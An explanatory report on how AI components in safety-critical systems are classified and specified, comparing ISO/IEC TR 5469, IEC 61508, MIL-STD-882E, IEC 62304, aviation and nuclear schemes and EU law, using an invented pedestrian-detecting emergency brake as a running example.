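TR 5469 lists eight elements that go into creating and running a model, each with its own class. For a neural network in a car, these include the framework developers use to train it, the compilers that translate it, the libraries that do the arithmetic, the finished machine code and the chip.

The libraries are ordinary C++ code. A routine that multiplies two matrices can be class I because it has an exact specification that a reviewer can check the code against. The trained model that runs on these libraries has no such specification, so it is more likely to be class II or III.

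An annex goes through the software techniques of IEC 61508 and repeatedly makes the same division. Coding standards and strongly typed languages suit the libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to models. Formal proof works for portions of the code but hardly for a whole AI application. For tools, the annex contrasts TensorFlow, a widely available training framework, with TensorRT, which converts the trained model into the program that runs in the product. The annex describes TensorRT as certified, which can support a claim that a car runs the trained model correctly, but not that the model is good at detecting pedestrians.

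Test coverage can lose its value as a measure when the software is a deep network. For hand-written software, IEC 61508 lists tests that execute every statement and every branch of a program. TR 5469 notes that deep networks typically contain no branching statements. A single test image can therefore run nearly every statement in the network's program. The team would reach 100% coverage in a fraction of a second without having tested images of a person in a wheelchair or of anyone at dusk.

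### The three-stage realisation principle

For elements that existing standards cannot fully handle, TR 5469 proposes a "three-stage realization principle". The stages are data acquisition, the induction of knowledge from data and human expertise (this stage includes training), and the processing that produces outputs. Developers still follow the safety lifecycle, but the stages make them examine the data as well as the program.

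At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, divide each into topics, and look for methods that address each topic. From these methods they derive acceptance criteria, which may include thresholds such as a limit on estimated uncertainty. They then combine the criteria into an argument that the result satisfies a general principle of acceptable risk, such as ALARP or positive risk balance.

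One worked example lists seven desirable properties for a camera network that has to recognise pedestrians, among other things. Specifiability, for instance, is about how to specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image, and domain shift is about whether the network is still operating in conditions like those of its training data. Some properties matter at more than one stage, so there are twelve combinations of property and stage. The annex works out one of them, specifiability during training.

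The annex's first topic is how to specify the data set: how many images, which objects and weather conditions, and how to divide the images between training and testing. The suggested methods are manual curation and active learning, in which the training process selects the images most useful for people to label. The second topic is the labelling policy. In the annex's example, two people label each image independently and a third labels a random 10%.

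Independent labelling would expose one careless labeller who skips pedestrians behind bus-shelter glass. It would not help if the written policy told everyone to skip them, because all three labellers would agree. The example data set is also limited to daytime recordings, so it would not include a man with an umbrella at dusk, however carefully people label the images.

The other worked example is a warehouse robot that stops when something gets too close. The annex suggests measuring the network's performance at the level of pixels, images, sequences and whole data sets. The choice of level matters for the emergency brake. Suppose that two detectors each miss a pedestrian in 30 out of 300 images, at 30 images per second. A per-image measure gives both the same score, even if one detector's misses are scattered and the other's are consecutive. Scattered misses delay braking slightly at worst,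 whereas 30 consecutive misses leave the pedestrian undetected for a full second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres.

Neither example gives a numerical target that a network must meet. The compliance criteria for the robot include test plans, independently reviewed results and predefined stopping criteria. Developers have to supply the values themselves.

### Classifying the emergency brake

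The detector is the only AI in the invented brake, because people wrote the rest of the software by hand. The detector is part of a safety function, the brake, so its usage level is A1 or A2, depending on whether the system can decide automatically.

The detector is A1, even though it only draws boxes and hand-written software decides whether to brake, because TR 5469 assigns the warehouse robot's network to A1 in a similar arrangement. That network produces only a depth image (a picture that records how far away each point is), while ordinary software checks the distances and stops the motor.

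Next, the team separates the technology elements. The arithmetic libraries and the compiled code can be class I if they pass a conventional review, and ordinary hardware methods apply to the chip. The trained network cannot be class I, because it is too complex to analyse weight by weight and has no full specification to check against. To justify class II, the team has to name methods for each relevant property. TR 5469 puts a similar camera network in class II, a useful precedent, but a team with different cameras, roads and training data still has to do its own analysis.

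The result is A1 with class II. The team follows existing standards where they apply, adds requirements for the trained network, and freezes the weights before the cars go into use. The ASIL does not change, because using AI does not affect how safe the brake must be. TR 5469 and Braband and Schäbe agree on this point.

A different design can change the usage level. Egawa and Mariani describe three architectures from the draft of TR 5469. In one, a simpler function without AI takes over when it detects unsafe conditions. In another, a supervisor restricts the AI to a safe range of actions. Where neither is possible, several AI components work in parallel and vote. If a conventional radar brake could by itself provide all the risk reduction required for pedestrians, the camera detector would become an extra and could move to level C. That would be difficult, since developers chose a neural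 network because they lacked written rules for recognising pedestrians. A supervisor against needless braking is easier to imagine. For example, a hand-written rule could limit how hard the car brakes when the radar finds nothing ahead. This would help the lorry driver behind, but the detector would stay at A1 because pedestrians would still depend on it.

### An aid that advises the operator

Level D is attractive because existing standards are sufficient for any class of AI used at that level. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) claim Level D for a system that advises people while a ship takes on compressed hydrogen. Hydrogen that leaks into a closed compartment becomes flammable at 4% concentration. An emergency shutdown that uses no AI closes the valves automatically at that limit, and operators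 can also trigger it by hand.

The AI system forecasts where the gas will go. Seven small neural networks estimate the size of the leak from the first ten seconds of sensor readings. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then predicts the gas concentration over the next time steps, with a confidence band. If the prediction approaches the flammable limit, the display recommends measures such as reducing fuel flow or starting ventilation, and the operator decides whether to act.

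The researchers argue for level D because the AI only advises and the shutdown works independently of it. This is a good reason to believe a fault in the AI cannot prevent the valves from closing at the limit. But level D requires that the AI has no impact on the safety function, and the stated purpose of the forecast is to let operators act early and so avoid the shutdown. If the forecast succeeds, the shutdown has to act less often, which is almost exactly the example TR 5469 gives for level C.

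An invented example shows why the demand rate matters. Suppose leaks would reach the limit once in 2 years without the aid and once in 10 years with it, and the shutdown fails on one demand in 100. The shutdown then fails to stop a leak about once in 200 years without the aid and once in 1,000 years with it. If engineers designed the shutdown for the rate without the aid, the forecast is extra protection and its failure is not critical, which fits level C. If they relied on the aid to reach 1,000 years, its failure would make the dangerous event five times as frequent, and even level C would be too lenient. The system would then resemble A2, AI that contributes to safety without deciding automatically.

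The forecast can also affect safety through manual shutdown. An operator who would have closed the valves early might wait because the display predicts that the gas will stay below the limit. The automatic shutdown would still act at 4%, but later than the operator would have. This is a practical concern because, with the estimated leak size as input, the average error in the predicted concentration was about 2.5 percentage points, more than half of the 4% limit. The test data include much higher concentrations, so the error near the limit may be smaller. Flehmig and colleagues also describe the leak estimates as slightly too low on average, which would make the forecast too optimistic. However, they define the error as the true value minus the prediction and report a negative mean, which implies that the estimates are slightly too high and therefore err on the side of caution.

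Their reading is defensible. TR 5469 puts aids that show a human supervisor the possible outcomes of a decision at "Usage Level C or D" without explaining how to choose between the two levels. "Impact on the safety function" could also mean only an impact on whether the function works when needed. A broader reading would leave hardly anything that people see or hear at level D, because a software partition does not block an influence that passes through a person. Even the speech assistant given above as an example of level D would be hard to keep there, since it can distract a driver and so cause the emergency brake to be needed more often.

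Level C is still the better fit for the hydrogen aid, because the aid is meant to change how often the shutdown acts, whereas a speech assistant does so only by accident. Reclassifying the aid would require little change to its design. Its class II elements would need additional methods, but the design already checks incoming sensor data and monitors for unfamiliar inputs. The aid would also lose the freedom to learn during operation, which the researchers mention as an advantage of level D but leave out of their design.

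### How firm the classes are

TR 5469 is a technical report that provides information but imposes no requirements, so nobody can comply with it as they would with IEC 61508. It presents its classification scheme, list of usage levels and table as examples. Flehmig and colleagues describe TR 5469 as an initial guide that leaves gaps without recommendations. Two companies can put similar products at different levels without breaking a rule.

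The border between classes II and III depends on which methods people know. If someone invents a convincing way to verify a certain kind of network, an unchanged network of that kind can move from class III to class II. Knowledge also differs between teams, so one with a specialist in robustness testing may identify methods that another doesn't know.

It is also unclear how good a method has to be. By definition, the additional methods for class II achieve the necessary risk reduction, but a team can confirm this only after applying them, and it needs the class much earlier to plan its work. TR 5469 puts the network in the pedestrian example in class II because methods are available for the desired properties. One of these properties is robustness, and another annex describes ensuring it in machine learning as "currently a difficult problem". A stricter engineer could put the same network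 in class III and cite the survey by Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, which found existing assurance methods inadequate for AI in automated vehicles. In practice, a team often assigns class II based on a credible plan, before it has evidence that the methods reduce risk enough.

### The entry on AI in the 2010 edition

Before these classes existed, people often relied on one line in the software part of IEC 61508 to judge what the standard allowed. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability* (Sovrano and Masetti, 2022) cites that line as a clear statement that the standard does not recommend AI at SIL 2 or above, and adds that the standard practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures.

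The line has a narrower title, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which TR 5469 reproduces. It appears in a list of software architecture techniques, alongside error-detecting codes, retrying after a fault and graceful degradation (continuing with reduced performance). Most of these are ways of coping with faults, so the line concerns AI that corrects faults in a system, not AI in general. It would apply to a network that estimates the car's speed after a wheel sensor fails, but not to the pedestrian detector, which performs the function itself.

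The broader conclusion may still be right for other reasons. Sovrano and Masetti list properties that AI can make harder to achieve, including correctness against the specification, predictable behaviour and a testable design. All three are hard to achieve in a pedestrian detector, and Lundteigen cites similar properties for her reading that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. But class I exists for AI that can meet the existing standards, so this argument rules out particular technologies rather than all AI from SIL 2 upwards. Sovrano and Masetti consider ISO 26262, which covers cars, the only safety standard they know of that allows AI, because it doesn't mention AI. That is weak permission, since a learned component would still have to satisfy the rest of the standard.

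### The classes in the third edition

TR 5469 noted that the entry on fault correction was under review for a later edition. The drafts of the third edition adopt the classes under the name "software technology class". IEC's draft scope for Part 1, the general requirements, covers class I and, together with ISO/IEC TS 22440, class II. It excludes class III by not listing it.

Part 3 covers software, so it matters most for a trained network, but its draft scope conflicts with Part 1's. IEC applies Part 3 to class I and then, after a semicolon, adds "software technology class II and III" without a verb. If this means that Part 3 applies to all three classes, it goes further than Part 1, which does not include class III. If the words "does not apply to" are missing, Part 3 excludes the class II software that Part 1 includes. The two drafts also cite different clause numbers for the class definitions,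 so the editors may have worked from different versions of the part that contains them. The final text may well resolve the conflict, but the draft wording alone does not settle whether Part 3 covers the pedestrian detector.

The dates for the new edition conflict too. The 61508 Association expects a committee draft for vote in early 2026, but IEC circulated that draft of Part 3 on 21 February 2025, with voting open until 16 May, so the Association's page is evidently out of date on this point. One listing for Part 1 gives a publication date of 7 September 2026 but marks the document as unpublished.

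The most advanced entries show both parts near the end of the process. For Part 1, IEC lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date of the final vote. For Part 3, IEC registered the final text for formal approval on 1 June 2026, and the entry also lists 24 August for the final draft. On this evidence, neither part is in force in early October 2026. The abstract of Part 3 from IEC (2026) already refers to a 2026 edition, while the Association expects publication in early 2027, and both are compatible with a vote that ends in mid-November.

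For class II, the companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, matters just as much. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it in three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project entry, describes Part 1 as requirements for use with the applicable functional safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* covers Part 2, which gives guidance, and BSI describes Part 3 as examples of application. All three parts cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a development tool.

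A technical specification can contain requirements, so TS 22440 could give class II the rules that TR 5469 only outlines. TS 22440 appears to be further from completion than the new edition of IEC 61508. Its Part 1 entered the work programme in May 2024, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, and ISO/IEC closed comments on the committee draft of Part 3, a stage well before the final vote, on 11 April 2026. The new edition could therefore appear first and refer developers of a class II detector to requirements that are not yet final.

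## How do other sectors and the law classify AI by risk?

A supplier of the pedestrian detector could also sell it for army lorries, forklift trucks or, if retrained on different images, aircraft. Each buyer would grade it on a different scale. Some scales start from the harm a failure could do, others from how much authority people keep over the AI. Legal classification mostly determines which procedure a product must go through before anyone may sell it.

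### Grading software without a failure probability

For most hazards, the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) combines the severity of an accident with its probability, much as functional safety standards do. For software, it replaces probability with how much control the software has over the hardware, because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine. The standard adds that historical data cannot supply that probability, because most software is specific to one application.

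An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently and totally disable someone, or cost $10 million or more. It is critical if it could cause permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital, or cost $1 million or more. A less severe accident is marginal if it could make someone miss work and negligible if it couldn't. The standard also has environmental criteria for each category.

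The control categories are paraphrased below, with invented examples.

| Category | What the software controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Hardware, with no possibility of safe detection and intervention by anything else | A network applies a lorry's brakes at full force |
| 2, semi-autonomous | Hardware, but with time for independent safety mechanisms to act; or a display on which an operator must act immediately | A network steers a slow mine truck that a separate sensor can stop |
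| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Commands that something else must complete, with several independent protections | A network asks for a valve to open, and a separate controller checks the pressure first |
| 4, influential | Information for an operator, who need not act on it to avoid an accident | A display forecasts where leaking gas will go |
| 5, no safety impact | Nothing that matters to safety | A network recommends music |

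The two ratings meet in a matrix that gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5, with 1 the strictest.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose an army orders lorries with the pedestrian brake and drives them in convoy. If a lorry brakes needlessly, the one behind may hit it and kill someone, so the severity is catastrophic. Neither a driver nor another system could stop the braking in time, so the software is in category 1, and the matrix gives index 1.

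The index sets the "level of rigor", the minimum work required on the software. At index 1, the developers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and do in-depth safety testing. If they leave any of this out, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager, who has no estimate of how often the detector fails, then decides whether to pay for the missing work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk.

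The matrix also shows how much a design change would help. If an independent mechanism had time to limit the braking, the software would move to category 2, but the index would stay at 1. If a radar had to confirm the obstacle before the brakes acted, and other independent protections backed this up, category 3 might apply, which would change the index to 2. The radar check could also make the lorry fail to brake for pedestrians more often, so the team would have to rate that event again.

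Moving from index 2 to index 1 adds only code analysis, which reveals little about a neural network detector because its behaviour depends on its weights. The index is therefore a sensible guide to how closely the detector should be examined, but the prescribed examination was designed for software written by people.

The standard has changed little in this respect. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the version amended in September 2023 as current. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a summary for defence procurement staff, includes AI and autonomy among the subjects the safety process must assess. In the presentation *MIL-STD-882E*, Defense Department officials DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. They also described plans for a revision F if the department decides to keep the standard.

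### Assuming that the software will fail

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, also avoids estimating how often software fails, but by a different route. Manufacturers assume that the failure happens and ask what it could do to the patient or anyone else. Under the 2015 amendment, they also take account of protection outside the software:

- **Class A**: a failure cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the risk remains acceptable once external protection is counted.
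- **Class B**: the risk would be unacceptable, but the possible injury is not serious.
- **Class C**: the risk would be unacceptable, and the possible harm is death or serious injury.

In a hypothetical insulin pump, a neural network chooses the dose. A large overdose can kill, so the software starts in class C. If a separate mechanical limiter caps every dose at an amount that could cause only a minor injury, class B may be enough. Making the network more accurate would not change its class, because the manufacturer assigns the class on the assumption that the network fails. The class determines how much development work the manufacturer must document. Class C, for example, requires a detailed design for each software unit, which is easy to write for a conventional dose calculator but hard to write for a layer of weights.

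Some defence engineers make the same assumption in fault trees, which are diagrams used to calculate the probability of an accident from its causes. Slides from a conference of the US defence industry association NDIA describe setting the probability of software failure to 1 as a typical conservative choice.

Assuming that software will fail is cautious when the software can cause an accident, but awkward when it is meant to prevent one. Suppose that a driver fails to brake for one pedestrian in 1,000, and that the automatic brake independently fails in one such case in 100. The car would then hit one pedestrian in 100,000. If engineers set the automatic brake's failure probability to 1, the calculated rate is one in 1,000, as if the car had no automatic brake. Engineers who assume certain failure cannot credit the brake with reducing risk. A SIL is meant to give that credit, so a class C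 rating and a SIL 3 rating are not equivalent.

### How much authority people keep

Civil aviation uses two scales side by side. The older one grades software and equipment by design assurance level, from A to E. Level A applies where a failure could contribute to a catastrophe, normally the loss of the aircraft with multiple deaths. Levels B, C and D apply to failures with hazardous, major and minor effects, and level E to failures with no effect. Aircraft designers have numerical targets for equipment failures, about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but they don't give software a failure rate. The level sets how many objectives the software developers must meet. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, has 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

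The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) added a scale for AI, which grades the division of work between people and the system.

| AI level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person to perceive or analyse information |
| 1B | Helps a person to choose a decision or action |
| 2A | Carries out decisions and actions under a person's direction |
| 2B | Shares a task with a person, who supervises and can take over |
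| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, but a person can override it |
| 3B | Decides and acts by itself, and nobody can override it |

A system can rank low on one scale and high on the other. A network that outlines the runway on a pilot's display is at AI level 1A because the pilot still flies the aircraft. But in thick fog the pilot may have no other view of the runway, and a false outline could lead to a crash, so the display could need assurance level A or B. A network that adjusts the cabin lighting without human approval could be at level 3B and need only assurance level E. Under EASA's guidance, both scales determine which objectives apply.

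*MIL-STD-882E* merges the two considerations into one index, which is easier to use but doesn't show the reason for the result. The hydrogen forecast on the ship, which Flehmig and colleagues placed outside the safety function, fits the description of category 4 because the automatic shutdown closes the valves whether or not the operator reacts. An explosion could be catastrophic, so the index is 3, and the developers would have to analyse the requirements and architecture and do in-depth safety testing. Software that directly controls hardware but could at worst cause a minor injury, with a few lost working days, also gets index 3.

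EASA's 2024 concept paper gives guidance only for AI levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, the agency published its first rulemaking proposal on the trustworthiness of AI, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal turns requirements of the EU AI Act into detailed specifications for aviation. A certified aircraft still needs design assurance levels for the rest of its software, so the proposal does not replace them.

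The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also considers autonomy. Its strategic plan has a provisional scale from 0 to 4. At level 1, AI provides insight without affecting plant safety, security or control. At level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect them, which a person checks and carries out. At level 3, it acts under human supervision, and at level 4, it acts without human intervention. Moving from level 1 to level 2 depends on whether the AI could affect safety, and only the higher levels depend on its autonomy, so a fully automatic system with no bearing on safety has no obvious place on the scale.

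Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has categories for safety functions, based on their importance to nuclear safety, and classes for the equipment that performs them. For AI, it commissioned a report from the consultancy Adelard, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which recommends examining the whole "AI-modulated system" before analysing the AI component. That system includes the operators, sensors, monitors, training data and the equipment the AI affects. The report also considers how autonomous the AI is, whether it changes over time, how well the system tolerates the AI's failures, and whether a person or an automatic monitor can step in.

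Regulators in the UK, the US and Canada published a joint paper in September 2024, which Adelard describes as a set of considerations for developing AI in nuclear applications. The paper supplements each country's existing rules and does not give an operator a single international grade.

A low autonomy level can overstate the protection that human review provides. Suppose a network searches inspection pictures of reactor welds for cracks and an inspector signs the result. If the inspector looks at every picture, he or she may still catch a crack that the network missed. If the network shows the inspector only the 200 pictures it flags out of 50,000, the inspector still has full authority but never sees the crack that the network missed. More generally, Adelard points out that operators cannot systematically verify the output of AI that processes vast amounts of data. An autonomy level describes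 who may decide, so an analyst has to find out separately whether that person has the time and information to decide well.

### When the law calls a safety component high-risk

The EU AI Act classifies AI as "high-risk" in two main ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts, medical devices and cars. The AI must be either a safety component of such a product or the product itself, and the product law must require a third-party conformity assessment, in which an independent body checks the product before sale. Article 6(2) covers uses listed in Annex III. Most of these, such as recruitment, are unrelated to functional safety, but the list includes safety components in the management of road traffic and the supply of electricity, gas and water.

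The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure endangers people or property. AI used only for non-safety aspects of comfort, efficiency, automation or quality control doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

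The pedestrian detector qualifies by its purpose. A learned cruise control is sold for comfort, but it probably qualifies too, because its failure could endanger people by accelerating the car towards stationary traffic. The definition doesn't specify whether to count other safeguards when judging that danger. If the emergency brake would stop the car anyway, lawyers could disagree about whether the cruise control endangers anyone. For medical software, IEC 62304 resolves this by allowing external safeguards to lower the class.

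Severity and probability have no direct role in Article 6(1). The legislators judged in advance that certain products need an independent check, and the AI component's class depends on that judgement. A component that could cause a minor injury and one that could kill many people therefore get the same label if both meet the two conditions.

The same label can also bring very different duties. Annex I of the Act lists the product laws in two sections. The Act's requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and other matters apply directly to products under Section A, such as medical devices. Most of the Act does not apply to products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft. The few articles that do apply include the classification rule itself, a new provision on real-world testing, and instructions to take the AI requirements into account in later rules for each sector.

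The emergency brake's detector is high-risk in law because an authority must approve the type of car before sale. But the carmaker doesn't have to meet the Act's technical requirements directly. Those requirements will apply to the detector only to the extent that the EU writes them into its vehicle rules. For aviation, the amending law extends the same instruction to several more kinds of rule.

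The European Union has also postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Self-evolving components in machinery

The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, has a separate category for components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions, and for machines with such systems built in. Manufacturers can certify most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess anything in this category. The regulation also requires that a self-evolving control system keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and that people be able to correct the machine at any time.

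It is unclear whether a network with frozen weights counts as self-evolving. Read literally, the term excludes it, because its behaviour stopped changing when training ended. The regulation's rule on risk assessment supports this reading, since it requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the intended evolution of a machine over its life. On a broader reading, "self-evolving" describes how the behaviour arose, so it covers any trained network. A safety argument for the broader reading is that a frozen detector can have all the weaknesses that make learned components difficult to assess.

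If the literal reading is right, the category covers almost exactly the systems that safety specialists advise against. Adelard considers it probably infeasible in most cases to show that every change in a continuously learning system will be safe, so it assumes pre-trained systems instead. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, covers only learning that ends before a system goes into service, and calls this a reasonable first step towards certification. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has the same restriction for AI that can affect a safety function. On the literal reading, manufacturers who follow this advice would often avoid the legal category and the independent assessment that comes with it.

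The answer also determines the class under the AI Act, because Article 6(1) depends on whether the product law requires an independent assessment. For many machines, only the self-evolving category would trigger that requirement. A frozen detector in such a machine is therefore high-risk under the broad reading but not under the literal one.

The 2026 amendments left the category unchanged but moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the EU AI Act's annex, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by a French body for occupational risk prevention, concludes that in principle manufacturers will not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

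The European Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements and apply by 2 August 2028. This obligation is firmer than the one in aviation, where rule-makers must only take the Act's requirements into account. Until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can use harmonised standards made for the AI Act to show that its high-risk AI complies.

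From January 2027 to August 2028, an independent body may therefore have to assess a self-evolving component before the new AI requirements apply. It can use the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements, including the short provisions on self-evolving control.

### One detector on a forklift truck

Suppose the supplier fits the pedestrian detector to a driverless forklift truck, which stops when the detector marks a person ahead. No other feature of the truck would make an independent assessment compulsory. The table shows how changes to the truck or the warehouse affect three grades. The SILs are illustrative, and the legal column uses the literal reading of "self-evolving".

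| Version | SIL of the stopping function | Usage level | Class under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People walk in the aisles, and the weights are frozen | SIL 2 | A1 | Not high-risk |
| A fence keeps out everyone except maintenance staff | SIL 1 | A1 | Not high-risk |
| People walk in the aisles, but a conventional laser scanner can provide all the required protection | SIL 2 | C | Not high-risk |
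| People walk in the aisles, and the detector keeps learning | SIL 2 | A1 | High-risk |

The fence lowers the SIL because fewer people are exposed to the truck, but the detector's job stays the same. When the scanner takes over that job, the detector becomes an extra and its usage level changes, but the warehouse is as dangerous as before and the stopping function needs the same SIL. Continued learning changes the legal class without changing the danger or the detector's role. A design can also have a usage level and still be unacceptable, since TR 5469's table does not allow continued learning at level A1.

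A conversion chart could not reproduce these results, because the first and last versions have the same SIL and usage level but different legal classes. A truck with both the fence and continued learning would be high-risk but need only SIL 1, whereas the first version needs SIL 2 and is not high-risk. If "self-evolving" is read broadly, all the versions would be high-risk, and the legal class would not indicate the SIL or the usage level.

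The SIL, the usage level and the legal class depend on different facts. The SIL depends on how much risk the stopping function must remove. The usage level depends on what the AI contributes to that function. The legal class depends on the product's purpose and the assessment procedure that its product law requires. If the same detector were sold for a car, it would be high-risk even with frozen weights, because cars need official approval.

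Different schemes use the same letters, which makes mistaken conversions between them more likely. A is the strictest level in aviation software, the least strict ASIL, and the class for harmless software in medical devices. Even organisations that use the same risk matrix can apply it differently. *DAFI 91-202 AFMCSUP AEDCSUP*, from a US Air Force test complex, relabels the five control categories of *MIL-STD-882E* as A to E. It also treats risks that the standard calls serious as high.

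## How does a safety goal become requirements on a learned component?

A safety goal describes what the whole car must achieve. For the emergency brake, one goal could be that the car stops before it hits a pedestrian in its path. The people who train the detector can't work directly from that goal, because the detector only draws boxes on images. Engineers have to work out what the detector must contribute, and then state it as requirements that developers can test on images.

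### From the car to the detector

The engineers can begin with the stopping distance. At 50 km/h on a wet road, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 19 metres to stop. Suppose they allow the detector 0.3 seconds to report a pedestrian, the hand-written software 0.1 seconds to decide, and the brakes 0.2 seconds to build up pressure. The car travels about 8 metres in those 0.6 seconds, so the detector has to find pedestrians from about 28 metres away. The engineers round this up to 30 metres.

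*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets requirements for a learned component in two separate steps. AMLAS is a method from the University of York for building a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for its use. Engineers first allocate a safety requirement to the component without mentioning any technology or metric, so any other sensor in the same place would get the same requirement. In the guidance's example, the component must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. Engineers then translate this into a requirement on the model, meaning the trained network without the computer that runs it. In the example, no box the model draws around a pedestrian may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than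 the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian.

Developers can test the translated requirement by measurement, but it covers only part of the original. For example, a detector that never draws a box would meet it. The team also needs a limit on missed pedestrians, a limit on boxes drawn where there is no pedestrian, and a description of the conditions in which these limits apply. One allocated requirement therefore becomes several requirements of different kinds. The examples below use illustrative numbers for the invented detector.

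| Kind of requirement | Testable example |
|---|---|
| Function | For each image, the detector outputs a box and a distance for every pedestrian on the road, or within 1 metre of its edge, up to 30 metres away |
| Performance | In the agreed test recordings, it reports at least 99% of these pedestrians within 0.3 seconds of their coming into view |
| Robustness | With water drops over a tenth of the lens, that share falls by no more than 1 percentage point |
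| Input space and ODD | The limits hold up to 50 km/h, in daylight or street lighting of at least 5 lux, for pedestrians at least 30 pixels high |
| Data | The training and test sets each show at least 200 different wheelchair users, a quarter of them at dusk |
| Behaviour under uncertainty | If the confidence score for an object in the car's path stays between 0.3 and 0.7 for 0.2 seconds, the car starts to brake gently |
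| Monitoring | If a separate monitor finds the images unfamiliar for 2 seconds, the car tells the driver within 1 second that the brake is unavailable |

How a team could derive a figure like 99% from the risk to pedestrians is a problem of its own.

The ODD describes the world, while the input space describes what reaches the network. With a typical camera (focal length 1,000 pixels), a child 90 centimetres tall standing 30 metres away is 30 pixels high in the image. If the carmaker switched to a camera with half the resolution, the child would be only 15 pixels high. The ODD would be the same, but the detector would be working outside its input space.

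The uncertainty and monitoring requirements address different errors. A confidence score between 0.3 and 0.7 means the detector has only partly recognised something. But a neural network can also be confidently wrong, especially about images unlike its training data, so the team adds a monitor that checks the image independently.

The requirements on the detector also depend on the rest of the system. Hawkins and colleagues allow less demanding requirements on a learned component if conventional components provide redundancy, or if a person can take over when it fails. If the fallback is a person, they want the allocation to account for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. A team that relaxed the detector's requirements because the driver is watching would have to consider how closely drivers still watch after a year of driving with the brake.

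### Where three methods place the step

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) gives carmakers guidance on AI in safety-related functions. It leaves hazard analysis to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and applies once a safety requirement has been assigned to the AI system. ISO relates the document's scope to usage levels A1, A2 and C in TR 5469, but the document itself does not use the levels or technology classes. Classifying the emergency brake as A1 and class II therefore does not lead to a particular set of requirements in ISO/PAS 8800.

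According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the specification recommends deriving AI safety requirements from six inputs. The examples for the detector are invented:

- **Functional requirements**: the braking software needs a box and a distance.
- **Safety requirements allocated to the AI system**: the detector must report pedestrians at 30 metres within 0.3 seconds.
- **Definitions of the input space**: the smallest pedestrian is 30 pixels high.
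- **AI safety properties**: robustness calls for a limit on how much raindrops may degrade the result.
- **Safety analyses of the AI system**: an analysis finds that the detector can lose a pedestrian for several images in a row, so the team limits the length of such gaps.
- **Functional insufficiencies identified during operation**: drivers report that the car did not react to people with large umbrellas.

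Drivers can't send reports until the first cars are on the road, so the list of requirements stays open after release. The other five inputs are available earlier, although a safety analysis gets more specific once there is a network to analyse. In Abbaspour and colleagues' account, developers start with the assurance argument and the AI safety requirements before they collect data and develop the model.

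ISO/PAS 8800 also emphasizes two-way links between each AI safety requirement and its dataset requirements. An engineer can trace the limit on missed pedestrians to the 200 wheelchair users that the data must show, or start from those images and find out why they are there. If somebody wants to drop the images because they are expensive to collect, the link shows which safety requirement would lose its support. A safety requirement with no link to any data is also a warning sign, since the network may have had nothing to learn it from.

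AMLAS places the step at almost the same point, in the second of its six stages, before data management, model learning, verification and deployment. Its scope is narrower, because it takes the allocated requirements as input and explicitly assumes that they are correct. An error in the hazard analysis would therefore pass through all six stages, unless the safety case for the whole car reveals it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the safety requirements in AMLAS as always based on the model's performance and robustness. That description fits the second stage, but requirements on data follow in the third, and the system around the model mostly handles uncertainty.

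*AI-FSM* (2024) comes from SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded research project. FSM stands for functional safety management, the procedures by which a company organises its safety work. Companies apply AI-FSM as an annex to their existing procedures, whereas AMLAS produces a separate argument about the learned component. The AI-FSM lifecycle follows the V-model, in which engineers work down one side from system requirements to detailed design, then up the other, testing each level against the requirements opposite. In a V-model, requirements on the AI component belong on the descending side, after the system requirements and before training.

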